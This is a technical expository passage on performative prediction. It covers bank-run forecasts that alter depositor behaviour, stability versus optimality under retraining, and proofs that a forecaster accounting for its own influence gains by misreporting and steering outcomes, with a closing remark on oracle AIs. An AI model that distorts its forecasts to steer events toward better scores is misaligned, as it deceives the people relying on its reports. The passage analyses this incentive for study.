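Farina and Perdomo's solution is to judge a collection of models together. Suppose an institution picks a model at random from a mixture each time it makes a prediction, and people respond to the model it picked. The mixture is performatively stable if no single replacement model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. An ordinary stable model is the special case where the mixture contains only one model.

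Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns regret, a standard measure in online learning. After T rounds, a learner's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, with both scored on the same outcomes. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the outcomes are, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the outcome. They prove that if developers run any such algorithm and then mix the T models equally, the mixture is stable to within the regret per round. They place no restriction on how people respond.

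The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary rival model on the data that the deployed models produced. The aim is to show that the deployed models' expected loss, averaged over the T rounds, is not much higher than the rival's.

1. In each round, split the expected difference in loss into the difference that actually occurred and a remainder due to chance.
2. The developers fix each model before its outcome occurs, and the outcome is a fresh draw from the distribution that this model induces. Given everything that came before, the chance remainder therefore has an average of zero. (Probability theorists call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence.) The remainders drop out when one takes the expectation over all the rounds.
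3. What is left is the average difference that actually occurred. By the definition of regret, it is at most the regret divided by T.

The argument does not assume any particular form for the depositors' response. They may react smoothly, at a cutoff, or perversely, because a no-regret algorithm already has to cope with an opponent who sees each forecast before acting. The proof scores the rival on outcomes that followed other models' forecasts, so the rival's own forecasts never affect the depositors' behaviour. The definition of regret therefore also lacks an influence term.

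Gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. For one probability under the Brier loss, steps of size 1/(2t) in round t bound the average regret by (1 + ln T)/T, which is 0.048 after 120 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. With those steps, each forecast equals the average of all outcomes so far, so the method is equivalent to refitting on the whole history instead of the latest month.

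In the central-bank example, starting from a first forecast of 0.5 and refitting on the whole history gives forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. The swings shrink and the forecasts converge to 0.5. A run happens in half of the months, so 0.5 is the best single forecast for that record, and the developers would gain almost nothing by switching to any other model.

Yet each of these forecasts is badly wrong for its own month, because the run never happens after a forecast of 0.5 and always happens after a lower one. A stable mixture does not have to include a self-confirming forecast, and this one cannot, because no such forecast exists in this example.

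Even where fixed points exist, a mixture of other forecasts can be stable. If the newspaper alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for the original bank, runs happen with probabilities of 0.158 and 0.821, so neither forecast matches the resulting probability. But their average Brier loss is 0.14, far below the best constant forecast's 0.25, and the mixture easily counts as stable.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter notion of regret, in which the rival may change its forecast every round and knows the true probability f(pₜ) that followed each printed forecast. If f is continuous, a forecaster's regret per round then goes to zero exactly when its average error |f(pₜ) − pₜ| does, though its forecasts may still move between fixed points. The newspaper that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 fails this test, and every forecaster would fail it in the central-bank example, since every forecast there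 misses by at least 0.5.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to two cases relevant to a newspaper. Depositors may remember earlier forecasts, so this month's outcome depends on the whole history. They may also read several newspapers, each retraining its own model. If every newspaper uses a no-regret algorithm, then for the outcomes that occurred, none could have lowered its average loss by using one fixed model throughout.

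The result requires a loss that is convex in whatever the developers adjust. In a follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. The theorem therefore holds for any kind of depositor, but it does not cover models with non-convex losses, such as large neural networks.

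### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

Developers would not need mixtures if they could always find one stable model, as they can for a single continuous forecast. They would publish 0.5, see whether runs were more or less frequent than forecast, and keep halving the interval that must contain a fixed point. Ten deployments would locate a fixed point to within about 0.001.

With many parameters this becomes much harder. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but researchers doubt that any fast method can solve all of them. One such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own. The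 result holds for a plain squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. For a tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's measure, the problem is already this hard with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

The idea is to hide a hard problem inside the response. Take any continuous function T whose fixed point is difficult to find, and suppose that publishing x leads to an average outcome of

(1 − λ)x + λT(x),

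where λ is a small positive number. The outcome is almost whatever the model predicted, with a slight pull towards T(x). This response equals x only where T(x) = x, so a stable model would solve the hard problem. If λ is small, the response is hardly steeper than the line on which outcomes equal predictions, so ρ is barely above 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that does not depend on any assumption about PPAD. If developers can learn about the response only by deploying a model and refitting it, the number of refits they need can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This applies to every strategy for choosing what to deploy next, not just to repeated risk minimisation. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that retraining usually fails when ρ exceeds 1. The bank, for example, has ρ = 1.245 and settles within a year and a half.

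A mixture avoids the problem because the collection of models only has to be stable on the combined data, even if no model in it is stable on its own data. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up paper reduces the number of deployments needed to find such a mixture by replacing ordinary retraining with a search that rules out part of the parameter space after each deployment. For a convex loss with d parameters and a tolerance of δ, the number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/δ), whereas in the earlier method it grew as a power of 1/δ.

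The same paper shows that developers can replace the mixture with a single stable model if ρ is at most 1 and the loss and response meet the 2020 paper's other conditions. They do this by averaging the parameters of the models that the search returns. The bank example shows why this requires weak influence. An equal mixture of the bank's two attracting forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, is stable, but their average, 0.5, is not, because retraining from 0.5 moves the forecast towards 0.1.

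### Stability and runaway feedback loops

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms such as gradient descent "prevent runaway feedback loops". In the loop they mean, developers find that their model no longer fits the data, retrain it, change the data by deploying the new version, and have to retrain again. The loop stops at a stable model, because retraining then returns the same model.

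When the newspaper starts by forecasting a 0.65 chance of a bank run, the forecast makes depositors nervous, and their withdrawals cause more runs. The developers then raise the forecast through gradient descent, and more depositors withdraw. This repeats until the chance of a run reaches 0.9. At that point, the developers have no further reason to update, because the forecast matches the rate of runs it helped cause.

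A stability check would not reveal the difference. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easy to verify because it is a property of one model. Developers refit the model on its own data and see whether it changes. The newspaper's model would pass at both 0.1 and 0.9, and its expected Brier loss is 0.09 in both cases, so the loss would not reveal the difference either.

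Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that the stable model sometimes has the highest expected loss of all. For example, suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p when the forecast is p. The only fixed point is 0.5, and because the slope is 0.8, full refits and small gradient steps both converge to it from any starting forecast. The expected Brier loss is 0.25 at that point, 0.10 at a forecast of 0 or 1, and between those values at every other forecast. Retraining therefore settles on the forecast with the highest expected loss.

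## How the result differs from optimising the score through influence

A forecaster that counted its own influence would compare the losses that different forecasts would cause, so it would avoid a forecast with the highest expected loss. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a lower expected loss, when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. Comparing optimal forecasts with the stable ones that retraining reaches shows the effect that the missing influence term would have had.

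### The optimal forecast for the bank

Setting q = p in the previous section's formula for L(p, q) splits the expected Brier loss of a printed forecast into two parts:

J(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The second is the variance of the outcome, which remains as a loss even for a forecaster who knows the exact probability. It is largest when a run is as likely as not, and zero when the outcome is certain. For the bank, the two parts are:

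| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Loss from misreporting | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 1. At that forecast, a run happens with probability 0.946. The loss is 0 if there is a run and 1 if the month is quiet, so the expected loss is 0.054. At the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9, the expected loss is 0.09.

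Moving the forecast from 0.9 to 1 makes runs more common and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.039. The forecast also becomes false, because a run is not certain, but this adds only 0.003 to the loss. The forecaster cannot get the same reduction with an honest forecast. If the newspaper printed 0.946, fewer depositors would panic, the chance of a run would be 0.926, and the loss would be 0.069.

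Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the ways of lowering the loss into learning, which means fitting the data that the current model produces, and steering, which means moving the data to where a low loss is possible. For the months that followed a forecast of 0.9, a forecast of 1 would have had an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the original forecast, so learning alone would keep the forecast at 0.9. All of the gain comes from steering, which lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.054 once the newspaper prints the new forecast, and supervised retraining never measures that drop.

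Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same difference as a game between two players. The forecaster picks a forecast p to score well against a probability q, and the other player picks q to match f(p). If they move at the same time, the only equilibria are the fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, it picks the optimal forecast.

Adding the influence term can leave depositors facing far more bank runs. Retraining from a forecast of 0.55 lowered it to 0.1, but gradient descent on the full loss raises it to 1. This happens because the threshold above which a starting forecast rises to 1 instead of falling to 0.1 moves from 0.6 to about 0.516. The same bank would then suffer a run in about 95% of months instead of 10%.

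The log loss gives a less extreme optimum. A forecast of exactly 1 would have an infinite expected log loss, because some months pass without a run. The best forecast is about 0.973, and at that forecast the true probability of a run is about 0.937.

### When the forecast changes only the average

Retraining and optimisation sometimes agree. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share price will rise by θ percent, and the actual rise is 1 + 0.5θ plus random noise that averages zero. Under squared error, a full refit sets the next forecast to the average of the latest outcomes. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

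If the noise always has a standard deviation of 1, half the expected squared error is

½[(0.5θ − 1)² + 1].

The lowest value is 0.5, at θ = 2. The forecast moves the price but can't make it easier to predict, so a forecaster that accounts for its influence can't improve its score by misreporting.

Now suppose that bold forecasts attract speculators, and the standard deviation of the noise is 1 + 0.5θ. The average outcome is the same as before, so retraining still settles at 2. Half the expected squared error becomes

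½[(0.5θ − 1)² + (1 + 0.5θ)²] = 1 + 0.25θ².

This equals 2 at θ = 2 and is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 1. The optimiser therefore publishes a forecast of no change, even though the price will rise by 1% on average, because that forecast halves the standard deviation from 2 to 1.

The two methods part in this example because the forecast changes how predictable the outcome is. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove this for a whole family of responses. Let the outcome be μ₀ + μθ plus noise of standard deviation σ₀ + σθ. The stable forecast's expected loss then exceeds the optimal forecast's by

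(optimal loss) × σ² / (1 − μ)².

For the speculators, μ and σ are both 0.5 and the optimal loss is 1, so the formula gives a difference of 1, as above. If σ is zero, there is no difference. Kabra and Patel also prove that there is no difference for many quantities at once, provided the forecasts shift only the averages and the shift is smaller than the change in forecast that caused it.

They conclude that retraining "fails catastrophically" when the variance responds as well, but they are judging it by the loss. The retrained forecast is more useful to an investor who wants to know how much the price will rise, because it is right on average, while the optimal forecast is a percentage point too low.

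The same conflict affects their remedy, regularisation, which adds a penalty that pulls the forecast towards zero at every refit. Suppose the speculators react less, so that the standard deviation is 1 + 0.25θ. The optimal forecast is then 0.8, and adding a penalty of 0.75 × θ²/2 brings retraining to that value. The expected loss falls from 1.125 to 0.9, but the price now rises by 1.4% on average after a forecast of 0.8%. In the original example, no finite penalty reaches the optimum at 0. Developers also need to know how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, since *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) finds that the best penalty strength is proportional to the strength of that effect. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this approach for probability forecasts because a penalised score is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even about events that nobody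 can influence.

### Why yes-or-no forecasts rarely agree

The variance of a yes-or-no event, f(p)(1 − f(p)), depends only on its probability, so a forecast that shifts the probability nearly always shifts the predictability too. At a fixed point the supervised gradient is zero, so the full gradient equals the influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p). This term is zero only if the response is flat there or the fixed point is 0.5.

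Even a fixed point at 0.5, where the expected Brier loss is flat, can be a local maximum of that loss instead of a minimum. The curvature there is 2 − 4f′(0.5), so the honest forecast has the lowest loss of any nearby forecast if the slope is below 0.5 and the highest if it is above 0.5. Retraining converges to it in both cases as long as the slope stays below 1. In the previous section's example, the slope is 0.8, so retraining converges to a local maximum.

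Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, find the same factor of two in general. The previous section's theorem guarantees that full refits converge when ε is below γ/β. The expected loss is guaranteed to be convex only up to half that value, and only under an extra condition on how the data respond. When ε is between these two thresholds, retraining can converge reliably to the worst model available.

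They prove it with an example in which the outcome is always εθ and the loss is −βθ × outcome + (γ/2)θ². Substituting the outcome gives a loss of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, but once ε exceeds γ/(2β), every other model has a lower loss, and the gap grows without limit as the permitted range of θ widens. The gap is smaller for probabilities under the Brier loss, where a self-confirming forecast never has an expected loss above 0.25.

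### How far optimal reports stray from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues ask what a forecaster would report if it knew the response function and maximised its expected score. They show that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees an honest report. For any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has only that fixed point and a slope below 1, but for which some other report scores better than the fixed point.

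Their construction makes almost every forecast nearly accurate. For example, if a report of p gives the event probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.07, the only fixed point is 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A report of 1 makes the event happen with probability 0.97, so its expected loss is 0.03. Near-certain forecasts have low expected losses when they are accurate, and the report of 1 differs from the true probability by only 0.03.

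Their second theorem shows that such cases are typical. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour any exact value or slope, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point. For a report to be both, the influence term would have to be zero exactly where f(p) = p, and this has probability 0 for a function drawn this way. The theorem does not give the size of the resulting errors.

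For the Brier score, the error of an optimal report is at most the slope of the response at that report multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5:

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|

The misreporting is therefore small if influence is weak or the report is close to even odds. In the earlier traffic example, where f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, the optimal forecast is 0.525 and the true chance of a jam is 0.5375, so the error is 0.0125, equal to the bound. In the worst case, the error in an optimal report is at most about 0.22 times the largest slope under the log score, compared with 0.5 times under the Brier score.

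The optimal report can be far from any fixed point even when its error is small. Perdomo and colleagues had already bounded the distance between stable and optimal models, and for one probability under the Brier loss that bound is the largest slope of f. For the traffic forecast the bound is 0.5, although the stable value of 0.533 is only 0.008 from the optimum. When the slope approaches 1, the bound allows almost any distance, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that large distances do occur. In one of their examples, f rises from 0.024 with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays there. The only honest forecast is 0.8, but the optimal report under the Brier score is 0. That report is off by only 0.024, yet it makes the event happen 2.4% of the time instead of 80%.

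### Changing the scoring rule

A developer might look for a proper scoring rule that discourages misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues find one for two outcomes, in which the reward for accuracy grows exponentially with the forecast. If the growth rate is K, an optimal report is off by at most the largest slope of f divided by K.

The difficulty is that K must be large. Keeping errors below 0.05 when slopes can reach 1 requires a K of 20, and an error near 2/3 is then penalised about 28 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Keeping errors below 0.01 requires a K of 100, which raises the ratio to about 17 million. A model trained on such a score would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

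With three or more outcomes, even that solution, with its drawbacks, is unavailable. For any proper scoring rule the developers choose, there is some way the outcome probabilities could respond to the prediction that makes every optimal report wrong. When the prediction's influence is weak, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### The simulations

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues computed optimal reports under the Brier score for simple linear responses. For yes-or-no events, they varied the position of the fixed point and the slope, from 0 to 1. Even fairly weak influence sometimes caused a substantial error. For example, with a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 0.9, the optimal report is 1, but the true probability given that report is 0.92. The largest errors matched the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at higher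 slopes because a response with a slope close to 1 makes nearly every forecast accurate.

They then generated 1,000 random responses for events with five possible outcomes. The search for an optimal report failed to finish within two minutes in 52 cases. In the other 948, the average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of five probabilities. Half of the errors exceeded 0.076 and a quarter exceeded 0.138. On average, the optimal report was 0.152 from the fixed point. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the five outcomes, and that distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of influence.

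These figures depend on how the researchers drew the responses. They sampled the effects of the forecasts uniformly at random, which often gives one forecast a lot of power over the outcome, more than most real forecasts have. They also assumed the forecaster knows the response perfectly. The simulations therefore estimate the misreporting that a score rewards once influence counts, but a particular trained model might not find or exploit it.

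### Accuracy and bad fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues see leaving out the influence term as an advantage. Readers can rely on a self-confirming forecast when making decisions, and a forecaster that reaches one by retraining has not searched for outcomes that are easy to predict. Perdomo (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, arguing that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them.

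In Perdomo's example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster that picks at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number is calibrated to any desired precision, meaning that its forecasts match the observed frequencies. Its expected Brier loss is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example, while forecasting 0 or 1 would give a loss of 0.01. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasters of this kind are also performatively stable, so passing a calibration test is not evidence that a forecast is the best one available.

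Whether 0 or 1 is better for other people depends on the event. If firms are choosing between two equally good plug designs, a forecast that makes one choice nearly certain spares everybody trouble. If depositors are deciding whether to empty a bank, it matters a great deal whether the forecast makes a run nearly certain or nearly impossible. The Brier loss does not distinguish between those two certainties, and in the bank example it is lowest when runs are most common. Restoring the influence term would therefore not protect the depositors. Developers could use a different loss that penalises each run, as Perdomo's framework allows, but they would then be training the forecaster to pursue an outcome.

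Retraining has its own failing, because it cannot leave a bad fixed point. Suppose it has settled at 0.9. On data from the months that followed that forecast, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for the current one, so developers would reject it. If the newspaper printed 0.1 instead, the expected loss would still be 0.09, and runs would be a ninth as common. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber for this reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that to confirm an optimum, developers have to judge every alternative on the data it would itself produce, which they usually don't have.

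Developers who knew how this bank's depositors respond to forecasts could move the forecast away from 0.9 without publishing one that was badly wrong. A forecast of 0.59 would be only 0.002 above the true probability once depositors had read it, and ordinary retraining would then lower the forecast to 0.1. But on data from the months after 0.9 was published, a forecast of 0.59 has an expected loss of 0.19, about twice that of the current forecast. No supervised update would lead to 0.59, so someone would have to choose it because they wanted fewer runs.

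## How chance, recorded forecasts and learned rules still favour self-confirmation

Averaged over outcomes, a supervised update moves a forecast towards the rate of events that followed it and rewards nothing else. A forecaster can still arrive at self-confirming forecasts in three ways that this average does not show. Random outcomes can fix a forecast at an arbitrary value, a model that sees its own earlier forecasts can learn how people respond to them, and a trained model might search for a forecast that will be right once people have read it. The main results about chance are theorems or short algebraic derivations, the results about recorded forecasts are theorems under strong assumptions, and the search inside a trained model is a conjecture.

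### Lock-in at a random value

Suppose depositors follow the newspaper so closely that f(p) = p, so the probability it prints becomes the true probability of a run. Every forecast is then self-confirming, and the average supervised gradient, 2(p − f(p)), is zero everywhere. Suppose also that the newspaper prints the share of past months that had a run, counting one imaginary month with a run and one without so that its first forecast is 1/2.

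This newspaper behaves exactly like Pólya's urn, a model from 1923 that George Pólya used to study the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. A red draw corresponds to a month with a run, and the share of red balls corresponds to the forecast.

If the first month has a run, the next forecast is 2/3, and a second run is therefore twice as likely as a quiet month. The first three months work out as follows:

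| Months so far | Possible next forecasts | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 1/4 |

For any number of months n, a sequence with k runs has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the runs, so every total from 0 to n is still equally likely. The forecast also has no average drift. A forecast of 2/3, for example, rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3.

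*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that the share of red balls is certain to converge, but to a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. More generally, if it starts with a red balls and b black ones, the value has a beta distribution, with density proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. Economists call this kind of behaviour lock-in.

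The early months affect the final forecast most. A run in the first month gives a 3/4 chance that the final forecast will be above 1/2. If the forecast is 1/2 after 100 months, the next outcome moves it by less than 0.005, and its total remaining change has a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.29 at the start.

A statistician could not detect the forecast's influence from one bank's record. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), the draws behave, given the limit, like independent flips of a coin whose bias equals that limit. If the forecast settles at 0.37, the bank's list of runs will look like that of a bank with a constant risk of 0.37. To detect the influence, the statistician would need to compare several identical banks with separate newspapers, whose forecasts would settle at different values.

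Few response functions equal p everywhere, so Pemantle also covers urns in which the chance of drawing red is some other function f of the share of red balls. If f is continuous, the share converges to the fixed points of f. It has a positive probability of ending at any attracting fixed point, and the random draws keep it from settling at a repelling one. For the original bank, the forecast of a newspaper that prints the running frequency can therefore end at 0.1 or 0.9 but not at 0.6. On the average path, a forecast of 0.5 falls to 0.1. But a bank run in the first month (probability 0.476) raises the forecast to 0.667, and from there the average path leads to 0.9.

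### Noise that fades as outcomes become predictable

The running frequency gives each new month less weight than the last. Developers who keep a constant learning rate η react just as strongly to the thousandth outcome as to the first. Under the Brier loss, one month's update is

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = −2η(pₜ − f(pₜ)) + 2η(yₜ − f(pₜ)).

The first part is the average step, and the second is the random part, which averages zero. Since the outcome's variance is f(1 − f), the variance of the random part is

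4η²f(1 − f).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the random part of each step has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the probability of a run, f, is 0.5, 0.06 when f is 0.9, and 0.02 when f is 0.99. Where the average step is close to zero, the time a forecast takes to wander a given distance is inversely proportional to the variance of this random part. That time is about 2.8 times as long when f is 0.9 as when f is 0.5, and about 25 times as long when f is 0.99. The forecast therefore stays longer near values that make the outcome more predictable.

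The effect is easiest to see when f(p) = p, because the expected Brier loss is then the outcome's variance, p(1 − p). Each update leaves the average forecast unchanged but raises the average of p² by the variance of the update's random part. This multiplies the average of p(1 − p) by 1 − 4η², where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected loss falls by 4% a month and halves in 17 months. Starting from a forecast of 0.5, it drops from 0.25 to about 0.004 in 100 months, although no update contains a term for influence.

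*Networks of reinforced stochastic processes* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti, 2022) studies agents that become more inclined to act in a certain way each time they do so. The case of a single agent has the same mathematics as this forecast, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the latest outcome. The paper proves that if the squares of the weights on new outcomes add up to infinity, as they do when the weight is constant, the value is certain to converge to 0 or 1, and the probability that it converges to 1 equals the starting value. A newspaper that starts by forecasting a run with probability 0.7 would therefore have a 0.7 chance of ending up forecasting that a run is certain and a 0.3 chance of ending up forecasting that there will be none.

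The running frequency never reaches either extreme, because its weights shrink roughly as 1/n. Aletti and colleagues show that weights shrinking more slowly than this, but faster than 1/√n, lead to an extreme in some histories and an intermediate value in others. They also show which urn corresponds to each set of weights. A learning rate of 0.1 puts a weight of 0.2 on the latest outcome, which matches an urn where every draw adds a quarter as many balls as the urn already holds. In such an urn, the balls added during a streak of one colour soon outnumber all the earlier ones.

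### Comparison with the influence term

The missing influence term would also have pushed forecasts towards predictable outcomes. If f(p) = p for every p, the term equals 1 − 2p, so gradient descent on the full loss would move any forecast other than 0.5 to 0 or 1. More generally, the derivative of the outcome variance f(1 − f) with respect to the forecast is f′(p)(1 − 2f(p)), which equals the influence term at a fixed point. Near a fixed point, the noise therefore decreases in the direction the influence term would have moved the forecast.

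From 0.7, the full gradient always takes the forecast to 1, while the noise, which has no consistent direction, takes it to 0 in three cases out of ten. The noise is also far weaker when the learning rate η is small, because its variance is proportional to η² and a gradient step is proportional to η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the full gradient would take the forecast from 0.7 to 1 in 47 months, but the noise would need about 1,730 months, or 144 years, to halve the expected loss. Averaging the gradients over 1,000 banks with independent outcomes would cut the variance by a factor of 1,000 but leave the influence term the same size. If runs spread from bank to bank, the outcomes would be less independent and averaging would remove less of the noise.

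Noise can matter even where the average update pulls the forecast back to a fixed point. In the earlier example where the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p, average retraining settles at 0.5, the forecast with the highest expected loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one bank, the forecast never settles. Let V be its long-run average squared distance from 0.5. Squaring the update and averaging gives

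V = 0.896V + 0.01,

so V is 0.096 and the typical distance is 0.31. That is slightly more than the 0.29 of a forecast drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The average expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.25 at the fixed point, so the fluctuations lower the loss even though no update aims at that. With a learning rate of 0.01, the typical distance is 0.11 and the average loss is 0.243.

For the original bank, the noise is equally strong at 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't by itself favour runs or quiet months, but it can move the forecast from one to the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, four runs in a row raise a forecast of 0.1 to 0.28, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.63. The chance of this is only about 1 in 220 in any given four months that start at 0.1, but it will probably happen at some point if a newspaper publishes for decades.

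### Learning the response from recorded forecasts

A model can also learn about its influence directly if its earlier forecasts are among its inputs. The developers might store each printed forecast with the bank's other data, or the model might read news stories that quote the forecast. Supervised training then rewards the model for learning how bank runs depend on the printed forecast, just as it rewards learning how they depend on the bank's cash reserves, because both help to predict the label.

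A model that has learned f in this way can produce the same sequence of forecasts as repeated retraining without being retrained. Suppose it takes last month's forecast q as the number that depositors are reacting to. Its best prediction is then f(q), which the newspaper prints. The next month, the model takes f(q) as its input and predicts f(f(q)). As with monthly full refits, a forecast of 0.55 for the bank falls to 0.1. Freezing the model's weights would not stop this feedback loop.

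Whether a model can learn f depends on what the records contain. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies models that take an earlier prediction as an input along with the other features of the case. Its running example is a lender that charges higher interest to people it predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper examines when the records are enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the person's circumstances.

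Past records generally can't show how a forecast affects the outcome, because a model normally gives the same forecast for the same features. Suppose a newspaper prints a model's forecast, q, of the risk of a run on a bank. The risk would be u if nobody read the newspaper, and printing q raises it to u + 0.5q. The first model learned from years before the newspaper published forecasts, so its forecast is q = u, and a bank with u = 0.4 then has a risk of 0.6. Three formulas fit every such record equally well: u + 0.5q, 1.5u and 1.5q. If the newspaper printed 0.2 for the same bank, they would predict risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and nobody could tell from the old records which was right. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever the forecast is a fixed function of the features and has some effect on the outcome, unless one can assume something more about the form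 of that effect.

The researchers reproduced the problem using census data on income and a simulated effect of the predictions. With 200,000 training examples, a linear model that took the earlier predictions as an input put all its weight on them, as the formula 1.5q does. When the researchers switched to a different predictor, this model made larger errors than one trained without the predictions. Recording forecasts can therefore make a model worse if nothing in the data separates them from the other features.

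Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify several kinds of data that do allow the separation:

- **Random variation.** If the newspaper adds random noise to its forecasts, similar banks receive different numbers, and the difference in their run rates shows the effect. The records then cover only forecasts that the noise could have produced. In the census experiment, even a little noise was enough.
- **A complicated deployed model.** Suppose risk depends on a feature x in a straight line, but the printed forecast also contains an x² term. Any curve in the run rates must then have come through the forecast. The proof assumes that the forecast's effect is linear and simply adds to the effect of the features.
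- **Rounded forecasts.** If the newspaper rounds to the nearest 10%, banks at 34.9% and 35.1% are almost identical, but readers see 30% for one and 40% for the other. A jump in the run rate between them measures the forecast's effect. Applying that estimate far from the cutoff again requires that the two effects add.

Random forecasts are the most reliable of these sources but the hardest to justify. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random, and a newspaper could hardly print random warnings about banks. But rounding is common and modern models are usually complicated, so a model may be able to learn something about its own influence even if nobody intended it to.

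Their analysis also assumes that a prediction about one person affects only that person's outcome and doesn't change anyone's features. Bank runs can violate both assumptions. A warning about one bank may frighten depositors at another, and withdrawals this month change the balance sheet that the model receives as input next month.

Once a model has learned f, developers could use it to find a self-confirming forecast by solving f(p) = p, or to minimise expected loss, as the plug-in methods do.

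### Influence credited to the wrong cause

If the model has no record of its earlier forecasts, retraining attributes their effect on the labels to the features they were based on. In the invented case, the first refit is trained on risks of 1.5u, so it estimates that a weak balance sheet is 1.5 times as dangerous as before. The newspaper prints 1.5u, the true risk becomes u + 0.75u, and the next refit gives 1.75u. In general, if the newspaper prints c × u, the next multiplier is 1 + 0.5c, and repeated refits bring it towards 2. For the bank with u = 0.4, the printed forecasts are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, approaching 0.8.

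A forecast of 0.8 is accurate, but half of the risk comes from depositors reading it. The model attributes all of the risk to the bank's condition. A regulator who used the model to judge how much a weak balance sheet matters would overestimate the effect by a factor of two, and checking the forecasts against recent outcomes would not reveal the error.

The error appears only when the published forecasts change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the added loss grows with both the squared influence and the average squared difference between old and new forecasts. If the newspaper replaced its forecast of 0.8 with 0, the bank's risk would fall to 0.4. The old model would still predict 0.8, so its squared error against the true probability would rise from 0 to 0.16, which is the squared influence (0.5²) times the squared change in the forecast (0.8²).

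A model can also give weight to a feature that has no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose that, through a fluke in its training data, the first model overestimates the risk by 0.1 for every northern bank. Depositors react to the forecasts, which raises the actual risk at those banks by 0.05, and the refitted model learns that difference. With an influence of 0.5, as here, the false association halves at every refit. With an influence of 0.95, about 60% of it remains after ten refits. If depositors follow the forecast exactly, as in the urn example, it never fades. The developers would see the pattern in fresh data every month, which is normally good evidence that a pattern is real.

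### A model that searches for a consistent forecast

Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, trained on historical events it could not have influenced. Such training might teach it an accurate picture of the world and a habit of matching its forecasts to that picture, even without retraining or a record of earlier forecasts. The training would give it no incentive to learn to change events through its forecasts, since doing so could not have improved its score on past events.

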